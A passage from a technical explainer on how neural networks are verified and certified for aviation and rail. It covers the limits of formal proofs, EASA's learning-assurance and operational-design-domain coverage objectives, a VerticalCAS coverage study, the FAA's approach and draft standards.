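A proof covers only the stated property and region. A network could satisfy all ten ACAS Xu properties and still give bad advice in a situation none of them covers. For image classifiers, the usual region contains only tiny changes to one labelled photograph, so the proof doesn't extend to the next photograph. Estimating how often the property holds in use still requires sampling. If a verifier proved robustness for all 3,000 images in a random sample from use, the 3/n rule would give 95% confidence that the network lacks robustness on fewer than about 1 in 1,000 images in use.

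Sometimes the region a proof covers only approximates the situations that matter. The competition's sentence classifiers take as input a list of 30 numbers that another model calculates from the text. The verifier checks a box containing the numbers for several rewordings of a sentence, but a new rewording could fall outside the box. In a benchmark on aircraft taxiing, a generative network produces the camera images from four variables. A proof covers only images that the generative network can produce, which may not include images taken through a dirty lens or images of an unusual runway.

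Littlewood and Strigini described this mismatch between a formal model and reality in 1993. They considered it a more fundamental problem with proofs than the possibility that the proof itself is wrong. In the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect answer, which could be a missing or invalid counterexample as well as a false proof. NeuralSAT, which finished fourth, gave 94 incorrect answers, and α,β-CROWN gave one. Vibecheck finished second with none, although its developers created it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool.

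False proofs can also go unnoticed. A tool called ACT reported proving all 200 vision transformer properties, compared with 123 for α,β-CROWN. But the benchmark's designers had removed images for which they could find an adversarial example, so few if any counterexamples remained to expose a mistake. ACT gave ten incorrect answers on other benchmarks. Ladner and colleagues describe a long-term goal of requiring tools to produce proofs that a separate program could check.

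Rounding is another source of error. Many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, but a computer running the network rounds its numbers, and the result can depend on the order of the calculations. An output very close to a limit may satisfy the property in the proof but violate it on the aircraft's computer. Some tools account for rounding, at least on certain hardware. A user can also prove a slightly stricter property than needed, which leaves a margin for rounding error.

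## What aviation and rail authorities ask of neural networks

Before a neural network can be used on a certified aircraft, its developer has to convince an aviation authority that it is safe. That authority is the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in the European Union and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States. Neither has final rules for machine learning yet, but EASA's concept paper on machine learning comes closest. Issue 02, published in March 2024, covers systems that assist people (Level 1) and systems that work in a team with them (Level 2). Its objectives for training and verifying a network mention coverage several times, but never coverage of neurons.

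### The trained model and the code that runs it

Developers train a network on powerful computers, then convert it into software or hardware for the much smaller computers on an aircraft. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes a W-shaped process that treats these as separate steps. Ordinary avionics development follows a V, going down from requirements to code and back up through verification. The W has two Vs, the first ending with an evaluation of the trained model on test data and the second with verification of the converted version, called the inference model.

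EASA's concept paper uses the same process. EASA expects the existing guidance, DO-178C, to be enough for the software that runs the inference model, with some additions for matters such as memory management. The inference code therefore has to meet the usual coverage requirements for its software level.

Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer report in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, a European Rotorcraft Forum paper, that EASA will at first accept machine learning only in items below levels A and B. DO-178C requires at most statement coverage for those items, so the first certified networks will not need MC/DC, even for their code.

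MC/DC would add little in any case. Bezzecchi and colleagues argue that structural coverage cannot distinguish between test suites for neural networks, because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree and a single test can reach 100%. This argument holds for code coverage but not for neuron coverage, which stayed far below 100% in Pei and colleagues' experiment with ten random inputs. The better reason to doubt neuron coverage is that it correlates weakly with faults, which Bezzecchi and colleagues don't discuss.

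They recommend that the two authorities work towards agreement through a common standard, mutual recognition of approvals and joint pilot projects, with clearer guidance in the meantime. They don't propose another coverage metric either. The three work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, which would have to certify the same network twice if the authorities didn't agree.

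EASA also asks for evidence that the conversion hasn't changed the model. Suppose the conversion changes the first threshold of the faulty three-neuron network from earlier from 0.4 to 0.5. The output should be 0 everywhere, but it is now −0.1 for every input from 0.6 to 1. Code coverage stays the same. EASA asks the developer to run the test data again on the inference model and explain any difference in performance, which would expose this error.

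### Learning assurance

EASA's name for the evidence about the trained model is learning assurance. It means the planned activities that show that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process, so that the model meets its requirements and copes with new inputs. These are the objectives most relevant to testing:

| Objective | What the developer provides |
|---|---|
| DA-03 | The parameters of the operational design domain and their ranges |
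| DM-06, DM-07 | Separate training, validation and test data, checked for gaps and bias |
| LM-04, LM-14 | A limit on how much worse the model may perform in use than in development |
| LM-09, LM-10 | Performance on the test data, and tests for every requirement |
| LM-12 | Stability under small input changes |
| LM-13 | Robustness in adverse conditions |
| LM-16 | Confirmation that verification is complete |

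The operational design domain (ODD) is the stated range of conditions a system is designed to operate in. For a camera system that detects runways, the ODD's parameters might include altitude, time of day, weather and blur from vibration.

The stability objective is close to the local robustness that most neural network testing tools test for, but EASA wants the size of the input changes to represent the ODD. A developer would start from the noise the actual sensor produces. In the experiments on coverage criteria, researchers mostly chose the limit on input changes themselves.

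EASA expects robustness tests to include conditions such as snow and fog, inputs from outside the ODD, and adversarial cases that don't come from the requirements. It suggests that optimisation tools could search for the adversarial cases, and that developers could retrain the network on the cases found. DeepConcolic could do this search. The failures it found would be useful evidence under LM-13, but its coverage percentage wouldn't satisfy any of the objectives.

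### Limits on performance with new data

LM-04 calls for "quantifiable generalisation bounds". A generalisation bound limits the gap between a model's error rate in development and its error rate in use, with a stated probability. One version in the concept paper is

```
gap < sqrt( (d * log(2N/d) + log(1/delta)) / N )
```

N is the number of training examples, and delta is the accepted probability that the bound is wrong. The VC dimension, d, measures how flexible a family of models is. It is the largest number of examples the family can fit under every possible labelling.

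If d is 10,000, N is a million and delta is 5%, the bound with natural logarithms allows a gap of up to 23 percentage points, which is too large to be useful in a safety case. Lowering the bound to one point would take about 1.2 billion examples. EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too loose for large models unless the developer has an unreasonable amount of training data.

The alternative is to derive the bound from a separate test set, which avoids the VC dimension. By Hoeffding's inequality, 10,000 independent test examples are enough to say with 95% confidence that the true error rate is at most 1.2 percentage points above the measured one. This is statistical testing, so, like the 3/n rule, it requires examples that resemble the inputs the system will receive in use. EASA therefore expects a developer who wants to use an approved function at a different airport to repeat most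 of the verification of the trained model.

### Coverage of requirements and operating conditions

Issue 02 requires tests to cover every requirement, as in conventional avionics, and also the ODD. LM-16 and its counterpart for the integrated system call for "a coverage of all pairs of ODD parameters" to confirm that verification is complete.

The concept paper doesn't define this further, but the phrase resembles pairwise testing, in which every value of one parameter has to occur with every value of each other parameter. Suppose a runway detector has three parameters with three values each: light, weather and distance. There are 27 combinations, but nine tests cover all the pairs. Each cell in this table is one test, and the entry is the distance:

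| | Clear | Rain | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | Near | Middle | Far |
| Dusk | Middle | Far | Near |
| Night | Far | Near | Middle |

The nine tests include fog at night, distant runways at night, and distant runways in fog, but no test has all three conditions together. A detector that fails only on distant runways in fog at night would therefore pass. The tests leave out 18 of the 27 combinations.

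These checks also partly replace structural coverage as a way to find unintended behaviour, one of its roles in DO-178C. EASA says its final checks on the data and the trained model support confidence that there is no such behaviour, and that explainability, the ability to understand how the model reaches its results, adds to this confidence. The replacement is only partial because tests that fully cover the ODD can still miss a fault between the tested points, with nothing like an unexecuted line of code to show the developer where to look.

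EASA carries over one idea from the treatment of deactivated code. A developer who buys a ready-made model has to analyse the functions that the aircraft won't use and prepare to deactivate them. Such a function usually has its own lines of code in ordinary software, but in a neural network the same weights can serve several functions. A developer could therefore ignore an unwanted output but might not be able to remove the weights behind it.

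### Measuring ODD coverage

EASA wants "coverage of the whole ODD by the test data set", but lets the developer decide how to measure it. One method it suggests is to divide each parameter's range into intervals, which splits the ODD into cells, and count the data points in each cell.

Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, turn this into a procedure and try it on VerticalCAS, a system that advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft, called the intruder. (They describe ODD coverage as mandatory, although Issue 02 is guidance and lists it among the anticipated ways to comply.) The system has five parameters:

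| Parameter | Range | Intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder's relative altitude | −1,500 to 1,500 ft | 100 |
| Own vertical speed | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 |
| Intruder's vertical speed | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 |
| Time to closest approach | 0 to 60 s | 60 |
| Previous advisory | Nine possible advisories | 9 |

Multiplying the last column gives 55,296,000 cells. Stefani and colleagues reduce this number in two stages.

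First, they treat the intruder's vertical speed and the previous advisory as single values, which leaves 100 × 32 × 60 = 192,000 cells. The intruder flew level in all their scenarios, and they regard the previous advisory as a way to keep the advice consistent, not as part of the encounter's geometry.

Then they remove cells that they consider impossible or harmless. A collision risk arises if the aircraft come within 100 feet of each other vertically at the closest point. With t seconds left, and a vertical speed of at most 3,200 feet per minute (about 53 feet per second), the greatest relative altitude that still matters is

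```
h_max = min(1500, 100 + 53.3 * t)     in feet
```

With ten seconds left, an intruder more than about 630 feet above or below is no longer a threat. With about 26 seconds or more left, the limit is at least 1,500 feet and excludes nothing. A second rule removes encounters in which the aircraft are moving apart vertically, such as when the intruder is above and the pilot's own aircraft is descending. This rule alone removes half the cells. After both rules are applied, 76,416 cells remain.

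The test data, 1.97 million rows from the researchers' earlier simulations, covered only 2,001 of the remaining cells (2.62%). Before the two rules, the data covered 6,455 of 192,000 cells (3.36%), an average of about 300 rows per occupied cell. A developer who reported only the number of simulated situations would greatly overstate how thorough the tests were.

The procedure also produces a list of the 74,415 empty cells, probably its most useful result. Each empty cell, unlike an uncovered pair of neurons, describes a situation, such as an intruder 300 feet above with 20 seconds left and the pilot's own aircraft climbing at 1,000 feet per minute. An engineer can judge whether the situation matters and write a test for it.

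### How much the reduction leaves out

Stefani and colleagues say the reduced set keeps every safety-relevant combination, but this is true at most for an intruder in level flight. Restoring the intruder's 32 vertical speeds would increase the number of cells from 192,000 to more than six million. Because all nine previous advisories share one cell, the suite could also reach full coverage without testing how the system behaves after most of them.

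The rule about aircraft moving apart is also questionable. Suppose the intruder is 300 feet above, the pilot's aircraft is descending, and 40 seconds remain. Continuing the descent is safe, but a network that wrongly advises a climb could bring the two aircraft to the same altitude in well under 40 seconds. The altitude limit allows for such a reversal because it assumes the fastest possible approach, but the rule about aircraft moving apart excludes the case from testing.

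Even a complete set of cells has the same limitation as structural coverage, because one scenario is enough to cover a cell whether or not the system responds correctly. Stefani and colleagues call ODD coverage necessary but not sufficient for safety. For example, if a tester divides the input range of the faulty three-neuron network into ten equal intervals and tests the middle two at 0.41 and 0.59, ten tests can cover every interval and pass even though the output is wrong from 0.45 to 0.55.

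Stefani and colleagues also point out that two similar situations can produce very different values inside a network. They regard coverage of the ODD and coverage of the network's internal representation as complementary. They suggest extending their method to the internal representation, but their study doesn't test any internal measurements.

VerticalCAS is an easy case because its inputs are five numbers with clear meanings. For images, EASA notes that nobody can list every possible background. In *MLEAP*, the 2024 report of a research project for EASA, Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues drew on more than 80 references on data completeness and representativeness and tried a selection of methods. They concluded that no single method is enough and that all need careful expert analysis. An earlier project by EASA and Collins Aerospace, described by Stefani and colleagues, divided an ODD into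 cells by just two categories, mission type and environment, and judged the result by looking at a chart.

A strict count of cells gives a very rare encounter the same weight as a daily one. Stefani and colleagues would allow developers to leave out improbable combinations if the authority agrees. Statistical testing goes further by sampling situations in proportion to how often they occur in use, so it can miss rare, dangerous ones.

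### The FAA's case-by-case approach

The FAA prefers to learn from individual projects before it writes general rules. In its 2024 roadmap for AI safety, the FAA favours starting with less critical functions and with networks that stop learning before they enter service, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues. When existing rules don't fit a new design, the FAA and the developer agree on a way to comply and record it in an issue paper.

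Collins Aerospace went through this process with a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude. The network replaced an algorithm that needed more computation. It was level D because the pilot could ignore its advice. Collins described the network and its ODD, explained the source of the training data and the training method, and supplied test results showing that the network met its requirements. The FAA approved the agreed method, and it didn't treat the network's place in a larger system as a reason to relax the requirements.

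This is a useful precedent for the kinds of evidence the FAA will consider, but it provides little information about structural coverage, which DO-178C doesn't require at level D. The account also comes partly from the applicant, since Cofer works for Collins.

In meetings with industry, the FAA has described six characteristics that a developer should turn into requirements for each system:

| Characteristic | What it concerns |
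|---|---|
| Precision | How closely outputs match the expected ones in the data |
| Behaviour | Outputs inside the ODD (intended) and outside it (unintended) |
| Expected error | A statistical estimate of the error in use |
| Level of confidence | A statistical assessment of how good the outputs are |
| Sensitivity | How much the output changes when the input changes |
| Data completeness | Whether the data cover all valid inputs |

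All six are about data or what the network does with its inputs, and none depends on which neurons a test activates. DeepConcolic's Lipschitz search tests sensitivity, and data completeness is similar to ODD coverage.

The FAA and EASA differ more on the development process. Most of EASA's objectives concern how a developer collects data, trains the model and verifies it. The FAA is more interested in evidence about the finished system and has criticised the draft industry standard for concentrating on process.

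### Draft rules and an unfinished standard

That standard is ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. EUROCAE is writing it jointly with SAE, an American engineering standards body, and hopes that regulators will recognise it as they recognise DO-178C. Bezzecchi and colleagues say the first edition will cover only levels C and D, because the working group hasn't agreed on guidance for A and B.

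The publication date of ED-324 has slipped. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft between August and mid-September 2025, and Bezzecchi and colleagues expected publication in mid-2026. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still lists the document as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. Reports with supporting information and worked cases are due in mid-2027. Even before this delay, EASA worried that the standard might arrive too late to support its rules.

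EASA published the first of those rules as a proposal, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. EASA describes it as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the EU's AI Act. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) lists AI assurance, human factors and ethics among the proposal's subjects. These subjects are too broad to show whether any particular test metric will become mandatory.

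The consultation closed in March 2026, and AVweb reported later that year that EASA had not yet responded to the comments. A second proposal will apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation. It was planned for 2026, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*.

EASA (2026) has released a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, with comments due by 12 August. The draft adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules. It also extends the guidance to Level 3, or advanced automation, where the person responsible may be elsewhere or absent. In an outline for a September 2026 conference, EASA still describes AI assurance as evidence that a system works safely and reliably within its declared operational domain. It also mentions robustness testing, performance monitoring and control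 of the data.

Until the rules are final, EASA can apply the concept paper's objectives to individual projects through special conditions and similar documents. So developers have to base their plans on guidance that may change before their product is ready.

### Neural networks under the rail coverage tables

The EN 50716 coverage table for rail software does not mention neurons. As in aviation, one or two inputs can be enough to achieve statement and branch coverage of a neural network's inference code, whatever the safety integrity level.

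The table highly recommends path coverage at SIL 3 and SIL 4, but how hard it is to achieve for a given network depends on how the programmer implements ReLU. If the code contains an if-statement for each neuron, full path coverage amounts to activation-pattern coverage, which is infeasible for any network of useful size. But if the programmer applies ReLU to a whole layer with one library call, the program's own code has only a single path to cover.

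The table applies to software in general, so it doesn't settle what evidence a rail assessor would want about a trained model. Aviation and rail share some groundwork. The ED-324 working group drew on *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, a French research group's 2021 white paper on aerospace, rail and cars. EASA cites the same paper on how to sample data and set data quality requirements.
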